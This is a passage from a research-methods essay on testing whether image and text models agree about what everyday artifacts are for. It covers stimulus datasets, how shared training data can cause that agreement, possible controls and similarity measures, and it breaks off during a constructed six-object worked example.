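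The photographs are also connected to text. Hebart and colleagues found most of them by typing the object's name into image search engines, so a person or program had already linked those pictures to the word. This is crosstalk, in which one channel influences another when the data are made. Searching by name probably favours typical-looking examples.

THINGS contains little about use beyond broad categories such as "tool" and "weapon". *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023) extended it to 53 categories and added ratings of size and 11 other properties, including how easy each object is to grasp, hold and move. None of the ratings concerns purpose, and objects with different uses, such as a hammer and a hairbrush, might get similar scores for grip. The ratings are more useful for matching objects, because a researcher can choose two that people find equally large and easy to hold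 but use for different things.

The feature norms of McRae and colleagues (2005) contain more information about purpose. They cover 541 living and non-living concepts, and 725 people took part, according to *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025). Thirty people listed features of each concept in their own words, and the published count for each feature is the number of people who mentioned it. The features include functions, colours, parts and broader categories, so the norms can help match objects by parts and contrast them by use.

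A count of zero doesn't mean that a concept lacks the feature. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) points out that in the original norms tigers have teeth but cats do not, because people tend to list what seems worth mentioning. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) finds a related effect when it converts the counts for two opposing features, such as warm and cool, into a preference between them. Most concepts score close to 0 or 1, because people who list one feature for a concept seldom list the other. The counts therefore don't measure how useful an object is for cutting.

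Oneata and colleagues filled the gaps by asking GPT-4o, a model trained on both text and images, whether each of 278 features was a common trait of each THINGS concept. The number of concepts labeled as tasting good rose from 28 to 335, and the number labeled as dangerous rose from 121 to 299, partly because the list of concepts was longer. In a check on ten features, GPT-4o confirmed 94 to 100 percent of the cases that people had listed, so it rarely missed a true feature, but the check did not measure how often it added a false one. GPT-4o is also a language model, and if its mistakes resemble those of the text models under test, they could make text look more informative than images.

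Binder and colleagues (2016) avoided the problem of unmentioned features by asking people to rate 534 concepts on the same 65 attributes of experience, such as brightness, pain, and movements of the upper or lower body. The ratings can show that an object is associated with arm movements, but not whether the arm is sawing, stirring, or conducting an orchestra. Only 155 of the concepts are also in THINGS.

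None of these sources has a complete set of human judgments about what each object is for. A researcher would have to collect those separately, preferably with one question about what the object was made for and another about what else people could do with it.

### Separating purpose from appearance

Objects with the same purpose usually have similar shapes, so the test needs objects whose purpose can't be predicted from their shape. The set below has six artifacts that combine three purposes with two shapes, two objects that people can put to improvised uses, and four animals as natural controls.

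| Object | Shape | Purpose or kind |
|---|---|---|
| Scalpel | Long and thin | Cutting |
| Pizza wheel | Flat and round | Cutting |
| Screw | Long and thin | Fastening |
| Button | Flat and round | Fastening |
| Flute | Long and thin | Making music |
| Tambourine | Flat and round | Making music |
| Dental floss | Long and thin | Cleaning teeth; can slice a soft cake |
| Saucepan | Round | Cooking; can serve as a drum |
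| Eel | Long and thin | Fish |
| Stingray | Flat and round | Fish |
| Snake | Long and thin | Reptile |
| Turtle | Flat and round | Reptile |

Each of the first six objects has one partner with the same purpose and two with the same shape. The scalpel, for example, shares its purpose with the pizza wheel and its shape with the screw and the flute. Each object is used in two comparisons, one for each same-shape partner, and a model gains a point when it places the same-purpose partner closer to the object. Scores on the 12 comparisons range from 0 for a model that encodes only shape to 12 for one that encodes only purpose, and would average 6 if distances were unrelated to either. The comparisons reuse the same objects, so they aren't independent, and a real experiment would need dozens of such sets.

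A text model and an image model that both score 0 may still agree almost perfectly, but only about shape. For their agreement to include purpose, both must score well above 6, preferably by succeeding on the same comparisons.

Objects that share a purpose can also share a setting. Flutes and tambourines appear together at concerts, so a model could pair them without encoding what they are for. The saucepan provides a check for the cutting tools. Like the pizza wheel, it is round and belongs in a kitchen, but it isn't for cutting. If a model places the scalpel closer to the pizza wheel than to the saucepan, neither outline nor setting explains it. A similar check for the flute would need a round object from the stage that isn't an instrument, such as a spotlight.

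The improvised uses separate what people made an object for, which philosophers call its proper function, from what someone is doing with it. On some accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia, an object gets its proper function from a history of people reproducing it for some effect, so a plate is for holding food even when it stands under a plant pot. Karen Neander instead holds that someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel that function on the spot. A researcher can present the dental floss once in a bathroom and once cutting a cake. If its representation moves a long way towards the scalpel and the pizza wheel in the second case, the model is probably responding more to the scene than to the kind of object.

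People also differ over improvised uses. Stoinski and colleagues found that an earlier study counted bottles, bricks, rocks and ropes as weapons, but their own THINGSplus categories do not. The labels for such objects should therefore come from an explicit question about intended or possible use.

The four animals also contrast kind with shape, but their kinds depend on ancestry rather than human purpose. An eel, for example, is closer to a stingray in kind and to a snake in shape. If text and image models agree on kind for animals but not on purpose for artifacts, the problem is more likely to be with purpose than with the models' general ability to represent more than shape. If they do equally well on both, the result supports a claim about object categories that is not specific to artifacts.

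The shapes in the table were judged by eye. Before testing any model, a researcher should ask one group of people to rate how similar the objects' silhouettes are and another to rate how similar their purposes are, then drop the pairs whose ratings don't match the table. Surface also affects how similar objects look. Scalpels, screws and flutes are usually shiny metal as well as similar in shape, which makes grouping them by appearance more likely, but the surfaces of tambourines and buttons have less in common.

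### Choosing the words

The simplest text input is the object's name. A name describes no scene, so anything a model associates with "scalpel" beyond the word itself must come from training. But English often names artifacts for what they do, as with "flashlight" and "frying pan", or for their structure, as with "armchair" and "tripod". The round cutter in the table is commonly called a "pizza cutter", for its purpose, or a "pizza wheel", for its shape. Spelling also affects some models. FastText, one of the simpler models that Oneata and colleagues tested, builds a word's vector partly from short runs of its letters, so its vectors for "penknife" and "knife" can be similar largely because the words share letters.

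Bare names can also be ambiguous. "Screw" is a verb as well as a fastener, and many of the buttons people write about are on screens. THINGS has separate entries for different meanings of a word, but if a text model receives only the word, its input doesn't specify which entry the researcher means.

Placing the name in sentences solves this problem and suits modern language models, which represent a word differently depending on the words around it. Oneata and colleagues averaged each word's representation over ten sentences. For Gemma, a language model from Google, they found that the vector at the last piece of the word worked much better than other ways of extracting the representation. For DeBERTa, they averaged the vectors for all the pieces.

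However, a sentence can reveal what an artifact is for, as in "The surgeon made the cut with a scalpel." Oneata and colleagues obtained their sentences from GPT-4o, which was also trained on pictures, so the sentences may also contain details that a text-only source would leave out. One precaution is to put every name into the same neutral sentences, such as "There was a scalpel in the box."

Definitions leak the most information about shape. Thomasson's definition of a spoon in the Stanford Encyclopedia gives both its purpose (stirring, serving and eating food) and its shape (a shallow bowl with a long handle). A model given the whole definition could match spoons with ladles using either part, so it is more useful to test the parts separately. If the text model agrees with the image model when given only the shape, but not when given only the purpose, the researcher has learned which kind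 of information the models share.

A photograph's caption with the category name removed, such as "a ___ beside a sliced loaf on a wooden board", tests whether the text model can work out the category from context. But the loaf and the board are also in the picture, so two models can agree about the scene without either encoding much about the knife. Removing the name also leaves clues such as "blade" and "slicing", and the caption writer knew what the object was, which influenced what they chose to describe. Longer captions raise measured agreement, but they also give more of these clues.

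A useful control is to pair each caption with a different photograph of the same kind of object in a different setting. For example, if the original photograph shows a knife beside a loaf of bread, the replacement could show another knife with no loaf. Agreement between the models that depends on the loaf should then fall, while agreement about knives should remain.

### Choosing the pictures

A picture of a knife on a plain background is the closest visual counterpart of the bare word "knife". It shows no bread or chopping board, so any association with them has to come from the image model's training. But Hebart and colleagues warn that cropped images may exaggerate the role of shape in how people or models represent objects. Plain backgrounds are also unusual in ordinary photographs, so an image model could do badly on these pictures for reasons unrelated to the objects in them. And the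 pictures don't show how big an object is, since a button can fill the frame just as a tambourine does.

THINGS photographs keep their natural backgrounds, so they show an object's scale and context. Hebart and colleagues avoided visible writing where they could, since a label on a jar might name its contents. But a kitchen in the background also narrows down what an object could be. A model that relies on the kitchen will wrongly place a pizza wheel near a saucepan and far from a scalpel, and a text model that has learned which words occur in recipes may do the same.

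A model can legitimately learn about an artifact from its surroundings during training, but surroundings in a test photograph make the result ambiguous. If a photograph of a knife also shows bread, the researcher cannot tell whether the model associates knives with bread or has simply detected the bread.

Oneata and colleagues average a model's representations over many photographs of the same kind of object. This removes incidental details such as a red tablecloth, but not a background that the photographs share. An average over a dozen photographs of knives in kitchens, for example, still includes information about kitchens.

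Ogg and colleagues presented the same kinds of object as words, as cut-outs on a grey background, and as THINGS photographs with natural backgrounds. Fifty-five of their 67 objects had a match in THINGS. Their picture tests used models that also handle text, so the results don't bear directly on unimodal models, but the design would work with those too. Its weakness is that the cut-outs and the natural photographs show different individual objects, so a difference in results between them may not come from the background.

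It would be cleaner to make all the versions from one photograph. In the first, the researcher replaces the background with grey. In the second, a grey rectangle covers the object and the background remains (a mask that followed the object's outline would still reveal its shape). In the third, the background comes from another object's photograph, so the scalpel lies on a chopping board and the pizza wheel on a surgical tray. If the models still agree about cutting tools when the rectangle hides every tool, the background accounts for at least part of their agreement.

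Pictures of objects in use reveal the most about purpose. A picture of a hand pressing a pizza wheel through a crust shows the grip, the motion and the result, so a viewer who had never seen the tool could guess its purpose. Such pictures can test whether photographs convey purpose at all. To test whether a model associates a purpose with the object itself, researchers also need pictures of improvised uses, such as a similar hand cutting a cake with dental floss.

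## Choosing models and tracing what their training data share

Good test pictures and words cannot make up for models trained on connected data. If people used the word "knife" to choose some of an image model's training photographs, that choice may account for some of the model's agreement with a language model about knives.

In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) compare 14 language models with 14 image models. They argue, by contrast, that the two kinds learn from independent data, at least when the image model learns without labels. They write that "the only common source of bias is the world," and infer that any similarity must arise because both kinds represent the world.

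Li and colleagues' masked autoencoder (MAE) models learned by filling in hidden patches of photographs and never received a word, but nouns determined which photographs they saw. The models learned from ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet's creators took the categories from the nouns in WordNet, typed the names into image search engines, and paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its category name. Li and colleagues regard the MAE results as their strongest evidence because they see no source for the agreement except the visual world, but this use of nouns to select photographs is another possible source.

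To guard against this, Li and colleagues left the ImageNet-1K categories out of their main test and used 5,942 others, so a high score can't come from pictures of the tested categories in the training set. But the other categories come from a larger version of ImageNet, and people selected those pictures by name too. A model trained on 1,000 noun categories may also have learned which kinds of visual difference tend to separate one noun from another.

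Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, are more cautious. They compare 44 image and language models and acknowledge that completely independent training data are "unattainable" for models of this size. Most of their language models learned from overlapping collections of web pages, computer code, books and Wikipedia. They use "independently trained" to mean that the models differ in architecture, training objective and data preparation.

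They give three reasons to think that shared data don't explain all of the agreement they find. First, text and images are different kinds of data, so there is little direct overlap. The files do differ, but a photograph and its caption can have the same content without sharing any data. Second, similarities persist between models with very different training sets, such as MAE on ImageNet and CLIP on captioned web pictures. However, words helped to select the pictures in both sets. Third, untrained networks show almost no similarity. This rules out architecture alone as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether shared data contribute to the agreement. Shang and colleagues conclude that how to separate the effects of shared training data from those of shared structure in the world remains an open question.

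### Three routes to agreement

A causal graph makes the possibilities easier to compare. In the chains below, each arrow means that one thing affects the next.

- **Human practice:** how people make and use knives → how knives look and where they lie → photographs → image model. Also, how people make and use knives → what people say about them → text → text model.
- **Crosstalk:** words → which photographs enter a collection → image model. Also, photographs → captions → text model.
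- **Shared design:** researchers' choice of architecture and training objective → both models.

Human practice is a common cause of the photographs and the text, and the test is meant to detect it. In most studies researchers try to remove the effect of a common cause, but removing every effect of human practice here would leave no artifact categories to detect.

Crosstalk from one channel to the other can make two models agree even if one channel alone would have led its model to a different grouping.

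Shared design could also make models agree, whatever their training data. Many image models and nearly all modern language models are transformers, and some have similar training objectives. BERT, an early language model from Google, learns to fill in missing words much as MAE learns to fill in missing image patches. Huh and colleagues suggest that deep networks favour simple solutions, which would push different models towards the same one. They also mention the influence of AI researchers, who often aim for human-like performance and tend to adopt whatever methods run well on the available hardware.

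Image and text models can agree without sharing an architecture. In Li and colleagues' study, ResNets, which are convolutional networks rather than transformers, matched the language models better than MAE did. Architecture may still matter, because the ResNets had also trained on category labels, which Li and colleagues suggest may have given them a slight bias towards categories.

Another shared cause doesn't fit neatly into any of the three routes. People photograph and write about what interests them, so an object that is common in photographs is likely to be common in text. Two models could then seem to agree only because both represent common things differently from rare ones. Li and colleagues checked for this by replacing the language model with two numbers for each word, its length and its frequency. The correct word was among the 100 nearest candidates for about 0.6 percent of the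 pictures, compared with up to 64 percent with a real language model. Frequency therefore explains very little of their result.

### How words select pictures and pictures supply words

Selecting photographs by name can create a category boundary. Suppose 900 photographs show equal numbers of seats with no back, a low back and a high back. A company builds a collection by searching for "stool" and "chair" and asking workers to confirm each result. The workers accept 90 percent of the seats with no back or a high back, but only 20 percent of those with a low back, which are hard to name. The collection has 270 backless seats, 60 low-backed ones and 270 high-backed ones, so the share of intermediate cases has fallen from a third to a tenth.

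The workers produced most of the gap between stools and chairs when they rejected the awkward seats, so an image model trained on this collection without labels could easily form two clusters. A language model that has learned the words "stool" and "chair" would also have two. The models' agreement might then look like support for Wentworth's view that the available concepts are roughly discrete.

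Names also determine which categories a collection includes and how often each appears. A collection with about a thousand pictures for each noun contains about as many corkscrews as chairs, though most homes have many more chairs. A list of nouns has no entry for a group of objects that look alike and serve the same purpose but lack a common name.

Captions also carry information from images into text models. The caption "a bread knife with a serrated blade and a wooden handle" includes details that a writer might never mention without a picture. A text model trained on many captions therefore learns about appearance partly from people who were looking at photographs. Some of the captions it trains on may also be in the test. Huh and colleagues measured agreement on pictures and captions from Wikipedia, a common source of training text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is a useful exception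 because OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from its training data.

A single web page can also supply training data to both an image model and a language model. The initial image pool for DINOv2, a widely used image model, came from image links on web pages in a public crawl. Language model developers use text from the same kind of crawl. A page that reviews corkscrews could therefore have contributed its photographs to one model and its paragraphs to another.

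Finally, some photographs contain writing, such as the label on a jar, the sign on a shop, or the word "SCISSORS" on a packet. A masked-image model has to reproduce parts of letters to fill in a hidden patch of a label, so it could learn that certain letter shapes tend to appear with certain objects. A researcher can remove writing from the test pictures fairly easily, but removing it from millions of training pictures requires an automatic text detector, which will miss some.

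### Why practice and crosstalk are hard to separate for artifacts

Words can affect which photographs of eels people take and keep, but not the shape of the animal. The boundary between practice and crosstalk is much less clear for a corkscrew, because words influence the object before anyone photographs it. A manufacturer sets out to make something that customers will recognise as a corkscrew, shops list it under that name, and customers search for the name and buy what matches their expectations. Other manufacturers then copy the designs that sell.

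On Bloom's account of artifacts, this is close to what makes something a corkscrew, since its maker must intend to make a corkscrew. The maker's concept then affects the object and also appears in what people write. This would be a genuine case of redundant encoding, but it would not show that a learner with no connection to human language would have found the category worth making.

A rough way to classify a regularity is to ask whether it would exist if people made no records. Cooks would still keep knives near chopping boards if nobody photographed kitchens, so that pattern comes from human practice. A stock photographer who puts a loaf beside a bread knife to make the picture turn up in searches for "bread knife" is creating crosstalk. In photographs, both arrangements show a knife near something used with it, and an image model cannot distinguish the staged one from the other.

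Some cases fall under both headings. For example, a shop that hangs its corkscrews under a "wine accessories" sign has arranged real objects according to words, and customers would see that arrangement even if nobody photographed it.

The confusion can also make language seem more influential than it is. In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that "hammer" and "hand" are related both in language and in what people see when someone uses a hammer. If an image model places the two close together, it may have learned this from captions or from many images of hands holding hammers. Tools are particularly prone to this ambiguity because people write about the same actions they photograph.

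### Ranking image models by exposure to language

Language can reach an image model through its training objective, which determines what the model learns to predict, or through the selection of its pictures. Researchers usually pay more attention to the objective. A ranking by selection comes out differently, as the most widely used self-supervised models show. (A self-supervised model learns from the pictures alone, for example by giving similar vectors to two crops of the same photograph.)

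To build DINOv2's training set, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) searched 1.2 billion web images for pictures that resembled those in existing labelled collections. They compared the images using a network trained on ImageNet without labels, and used no captions or other text.

The labelled collections still determined what the search would find. Oquab and colleagues included all 14.2 million pictures in ImageNet-22k, the larger version of ImageNet. They added 56.8 million web images that resembled those pictures, four for each, and 41.0 million that resembled pictures in ImageNet-1K, 32 for each. Although DINOv2 receives no nouns in training, these 112.0 million pictures, about 79 percent of its 142.1 million training pictures, are in the set because they belong to or resemble a collection that people organised by nouns. Much of the remainder resembles other labelled collections, including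 sets of cars, aircraft, food and pets.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a successor to DINOv2 with a much larger and less noun-driven training set. Its developers started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2's representations to group similar pictures at five levels of detail, from 200 million small groups to 25,000 large ones, then sampled evenly across the groups to obtain 1.689 billion pictures. They also added web images that resembled labelled collections, and ImageNet itself. Because the grouping relied on DINOv2, ImageNet had some influence even on the pictures that were not selected by comparison with it.

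The same influence extends to other models. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a collection of 161 million images that includes ImageNet. A DINOv2 network selected most of the other images from a pool of 2 billion.

*DINOv3* provides some evidence of how much this selection matters. It compares versions of the model trained for a shorter period on differently prepared data, testing how well each supports classification. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of versions trained on unselected pictures and on pictures chosen by similarity to labelled collections.

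| Test | Unselected | Chosen by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, by nearest neighbours | 80.1 | 84.0 |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 70.3 | 70.7 |
| iNaturalist (plant and animal species) | 70.1 | 86.0 |

Selecting the training pictures made a large difference for species and almost none for household objects. This is encouraging for redundant encoding, because it suggests that an image model can learn to tell everyday artifacts apart by training on pictures that nobody chose by noun. The evidence is indirect, though, because the scores measure how well a classifier can use the representations once it has labelled examples, not whether the model arranges artifacts as a text model does. Even the unselected pictures reflect people's choices about what to photograph and post.

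Training a model without captions doesn't remove their effect on which images were selected for training. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) introduced Web-DINO, a family of models trained only on the images in MetaCLIP, a collection of captioned web images. The paper describes these data as less curated than DINOv2's, and DINOv2's as closely matched to standard vision tests. But MetaCLIP's creators selected the images by checking their captions against a long list of terms, partly drawn from WordNet.

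The table below compares the main options.

| Image model | Language in the objective | Language in the selection of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MAE trained on ImageNet-1K | None | People chose every picture by category name |
| DINOv2 | None | About 79 percent are from ImageNet or resemble its pictures |
| DINOv3 | None | Mostly indirect, through DINOv2's representations; some labelled collections |
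| Web-DINO | None | Captions determined which pictures to keep |
| ResNet classifier | One category label per picture | People chose every picture by category name |
| CLIP | A caption for each picture | Every picture has a caption |
| GPT-4o, Gemini | Text and pictures together | Developers disclose few details |

MAE has one of the purest objectives, but on this dataset it is more exposed to nouns through data selection than DINOv3 is. A researcher should therefore test several models and check whether agreement changes with exposure to language. If text models agree with CLIP about the scalpel and the pizza wheel but not with DINOv3, captions may have taught CLIP to give weight to purpose.

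Comparisons between existing models are hard to interpret because the models differ in several ways at once. Chen and colleagues compared three image models with the same architecture: MoCo (which learns from pictures alone), a ResNet classifier, and CLIP. One of their several picture sets had 95 objects, 35 of them small enough to handle. Across the sets, correlations between the models' similarity structures ranged from 0.43 to 0.63. The match with human similarity judgments improved from MoCo to ResNet to CLIP, as one would expect if language makes a model's groupings more human.

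But CLIP also learned from far more pictures. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP-style model and a self-supervised model on the same 15 million pictures, and the CLIP-style model's advantage in predicting brain activity shrank. Li and colleagues also found that CLIP agreed with language models more than their other image models did, but warned that the difference in training data made a direct comparison unfair.

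A cleaner approach is to keep everything fixed except the training target. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) compares image networks with the same architecture, training pictures and random starting values. Some learned to predict category labels, and others learned to predict a language model's representations of the pictures' descriptions. The second group matched people's sense of similarity better, and only the training target can explain the difference. The same design would work for artifacts if researchers added a third group with a purely visual target and scored all three on objects that have the same shape but different purposes.

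Huh and colleagues also report that CLIP agreed less with language models after further training to classify ImageNet pictures. Labels are English words too, so this suggests that one noun per picture conveys much less of what language models represent than a full caption does.

Human judgments are not a language-free standard for any of these models. In 33 stroke patients, Chen and colleagues measured the nerve fibres that connect a visual area of the brain with a language area. In patients with more damage to this connection, CLIP accounted for activity in the visual area less well and MoCo accounted for it better. This is a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that language affects how people represent the objects they see. An image model that closely matches human judgments may therefore match something that language has already shaped.

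### Which text models have learned from pictures

Text models also vary in their exposure to images. BERT, GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, the four families that Li and colleagues tested, learned from text alone. Many newer models also learn from images, including Meta's Llama 4 and most sizes of Google's Gemma 3. A researcher can't tell from the family name whether a model is text-only, because Llama 2 and Gemma 2 are and some of their successors are not.

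A model can accept pictures as input even though its text representations don't depend on them. Meta built the vision versions of Llama 3.2 by attaching an image component to a finished language model and leaving the language model's weights unchanged. Given text alone, such a model represents "corkscrew" just as the original language model did. If developers train all the weights on text and pictures together, the model belongs with CLIP as a jointly trained comparison.

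A text-only model can still learn from pictures indirectly, through text that multimodal models wrote. Its developers may have trained it on such text, which is now also common on the web. A multimodal model's description of a corkscrew, for example, can contain details the model learned from photographs. Models from before about 2023 largely avoid this problem, but they are weaker, and Huh and colleagues found that weaker language models agree less with image models. A low agreement score for an old model could therefore reflect either cleaner data or lower ability.

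One solution is to train new models of equal size on text that differs only in how much of it describes pictures. A cheaper one is to use a model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training text. A researcher can then search that text for captions and count how often it describes, say, the shape of a pizza wheel.

### Controls and what each removes

No single control removes crosstalk completely and leaves human practice untouched. The main options are as follows.

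| Control | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Text and pictures from separate websites | Captions and articles about the same photographs | Common vocabulary, and selection of pictures by name |
| Children's head-camera video | Deliberate framing, and selection of pictures by name or caption | Homes full of objects that adults made and arranged |
| Text from before photography, or without captions | Descriptions that people wrote while looking at photographs | The effect of nouns on the choice of pictures |
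| Text and pictures from communities with different tools | Customs specific to one community | Physical limits on what works as a tool |
| Artificial worlds | Every connection that the experimenter leaves out | Doubt about whether real data behave the same way |

**Separate websites.** A researcher could divide websites into groups A and B, then train a text model on text from A, one image model on pictures from A, and another on the same number of pictures from B. If the text model agrees more with the image model from its own group, publishing text and pictures together probably accounts for the difference. This test would miss some crosstalk, because people who publish on either group of websites use the word "knife" and may have used it to choose their photographs. No published comparison of text and image models appears to have used fully separate sources. Shang and colleagues are probably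 right that this is infeasible for the largest models, but smaller ones would be enough to measure the difference.

A camera on a child's head records whatever the child faces. Nobody frames the shots, searches for them by name or discards untypical ones. The recorded speech also has little to do with what is in view. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses CLIP to measure how well language and pictures match in several collections, and finds differences of orders of magnitude. Captioned photographs match closely and instructional videos moderately, while recordings from BabyView, a collection of children's head-camera video, are close to the level of random pairings.

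CLIP might give scores that are too low for scenes filmed from a toddler's height, because it was trained mostly on ordinary web pictures. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) therefore checks CLIP's scores against human judgments before using CLIP on a large set of recordings. It similarly concludes that moments when someone says "look at the ball" and a ball is in view are rare compared with the pairings in machine learning datasets.

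Orhan and Lake (2024) trained image models on about 200 hours of this kind of video from one child, using no speech or labels. On average, the best of these did about 70 percent as well as a strong model trained on ImageNet. *Objects Before Words* (2026) cites this as evidence that high-level visual representations can emerge from a child's view with little built-in structure. It also describes CVCL, a model that learns from a child's video frames and the accompanying speech. CVCL would be a useful jointly trained comparison but could not serve as the image-only model.

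The next step would be to compare an image model of this kind with a text model that learned from separate sources, which no published study appears to have done. *EgoBabyVLM* tests vision, language and the connection between them in models that learn only from BabyView, but not whether separate models arrange artifacts alike. The comparison would have to use objects that children see at home, such as cups, spoons and chairs, because toddlers rarely see specialized tools such as scalpels in use. Video also shows objects in use more often than still photographs do, so a high score could mean that movement reveals what objects are for. A researcher could check this by training a second model on single frames in random order.

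**Older text and text without captions.** Text from before about 1840 can't contain captions to photographs, though it can contain captions to other pictures, such as the engravings of craftsmen's tools in Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. Of the six main test objects in the previous section, it would cover flutes, tambourines, screws, buttons and scalpels, but not pizza wheels. Removing captions from modern text keeps the full range of objects, although an automatic filter will miss some captions.

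In both versions, nouns can still determine which photographs the image model sees. The word "knife" is much older than photography, so a model trained on old text and one trained on ImageNet could still agree because people used that word to collect the pictures. Controls on text therefore work best when combined with pictures that nobody selected by name, such as head-camera video.

**Communities with different tools.** Suppose one community eats with forks and another with chopsticks. A researcher could train a text model and an image model on data from each community, then compare all four pairings of text and image models. If local customs produce the agreement, models from the same community should agree better about eating tools than models from different communities. Models from different communities should still agree if the agreement comes from physical requirements, such as the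 need for a thin edge to cut. The comparison would be most informative for objects that differ between the communities. Knives, or another tool that both communities use, could serve as a check that the models are equally good.

This control removes crosstalk, but it also tests how far a category depends on particular customs, so low agreement between communities would not count against redundant encoding within each of them. The two sets of text would also have to be translated or matched by object, and a translator who decides that two words mean the same thing adds a new connection between the two sets.

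An experimenter who generates artificial data knows exactly what the channels have in common. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues varied the redundancy in such data but not the crosstalk. Both of their encoders also learned from the same labels, which connected the channels.

An experiment closer to the question about artifacts would use generated objects, each with a shape, a purpose and a typical setting. One model would train on unlabeled images of the objects and the other on unlabeled sentences about them. The experimenter could then vary how much the images reveal about purpose and, separately, the share of images selected by their descriptions. If agreement about purpose rose with selection while the information in each image stayed the same, the increase would directly measure crosstalk. Researchers could also vary the share of caption-selected images in real training data, for example from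 none to half to all, and see whether agreement about scalpels and pizza wheels changes.

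## Measuring agreement between image and text representations

After choosing the objects and models, a researcher has two lists of vectors, one from the image model and one from the text model, each with one vector per object. The usual measures compare how the objects relate to one another in each list, fit a mapping from one list to the other, or test each list for a specific property. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

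### What each measure compares

In the formulas below, X is the table of image vectors and Y is the table of text vectors. Row i of each table is the vector for object i, and there are n objects.

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an object's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

N_X(i) is the set of the k objects closest to object i in the image model, and N_Y(i) is the corresponding set in the text model. The score depends only on which objects are in these sets, not on their order or exact distances from i. Two unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average.

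Huh and colleagues used this score with k = 10 on 1,024 captioned pictures, so their chance level was about 0.01. They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. This is reasonable for artifacts too, since whether scissors are close to knives matters more than whether a sofa or a bus is closer to a knife.

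Linear CKA takes every pair of objects into account. The researcher first subtracts the average vector from each table, which gives X_c and Y_c, and then calculates

CKA = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ × ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 when the two models' tables of inner products are proportional to each other. Rotating all of a model's vectors, or enlarging them all equally, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single coordinate does not. Coordinates with a large variance dominate the score, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

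RSA uses only the order of the distances. Each model gives n(n − 1)/2 distances between pairs of objects, here called d_X and d_Y, and

RSA = correlation between rank(d_X) and rank(d_Y)

A distortion that stretches long distances more than short ones can lower CKA, but it leaves RSA unchanged as long as it preserves the order of the distances. Such distortions seem to matter little in practice. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, fitted one model's distances to the other's for 136 pairs of image and language models. Allowing any order-preserving stretch typically explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit did, so the models differ mostly in which objects they place closer together.

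RSA also gives every pair equal weight. A list of 60 objects has 1,770 pairs, and a researcher may have no expectation about most of them, such as "corkscrew and ladder".

Retrieval after a fitted rotation, also called a Procrustes fit, tests whether one set of vectors can be turned to line up with the other. The researcher finds the rotation Q, with reflections allowed, that minimises

‖X − YQ‖

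The solution is Q = VUᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, which splits the matrix into two rotations and a stretch. The image and text vectors must have the same number of entries, so the researcher may first have to shorten the longer ones or pad the shorter ones with zeros. After fitting Q on some of the objects, the researcher applies it to the rest and counts how often the text vector nearest to a picture is the one for the correct name, such as "corkscrew" for a picture of a corkscrew. If the correct name only has to be among the r nearest of N candidates, the chance level is r/N.

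Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation can almost align a small number of unrelated pairs. Testing on new objects is therefore essential. Retrieval also counts only exact matches as correct. If the nearest name to the corkscrew is "bottle opener", the model fails, although it may have placed the corkscrew among objects with a similar purpose. It is therefore worth examining which errors the model makes as well as how many.

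A linear probe tests for a named property F, such as "made for cutting". For an object with vector v, it estimates

P(F | v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

The researcher fits a separate probe for each model, estimating the weights w and the constant b on some kinds of object and testing them on others. If photographs of the same corkscrew appear in both the fitting set and the test set, the probe may pass the test only by recognising that corkscrew.

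Probe accuracy should also be compared with the right baseline. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict from one language model's representations whether it would answer a question correctly, then applied them to other language models. Average accuracy was 66 percent, which is 11 points higher than with shuffled labels but only about 3 points higher than the 62.9 percent achieved by always predicting the more common outcome.

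### Six objects worked by hand

The numbers in this example are constructed. Suppose a text model and an image model assign the following similarities to six objects.

| Text model | Knife | Scissors | Saw | Cup | Bowl | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 1 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.68 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Saw | 0.57 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
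| Cup | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Bowl | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1 |

| Image model | Knife | Scissors | Saw | Cup | Bowl | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 1 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Scissors | 0.66 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Saw | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Cup | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
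| Bowl | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Bottle | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1 |

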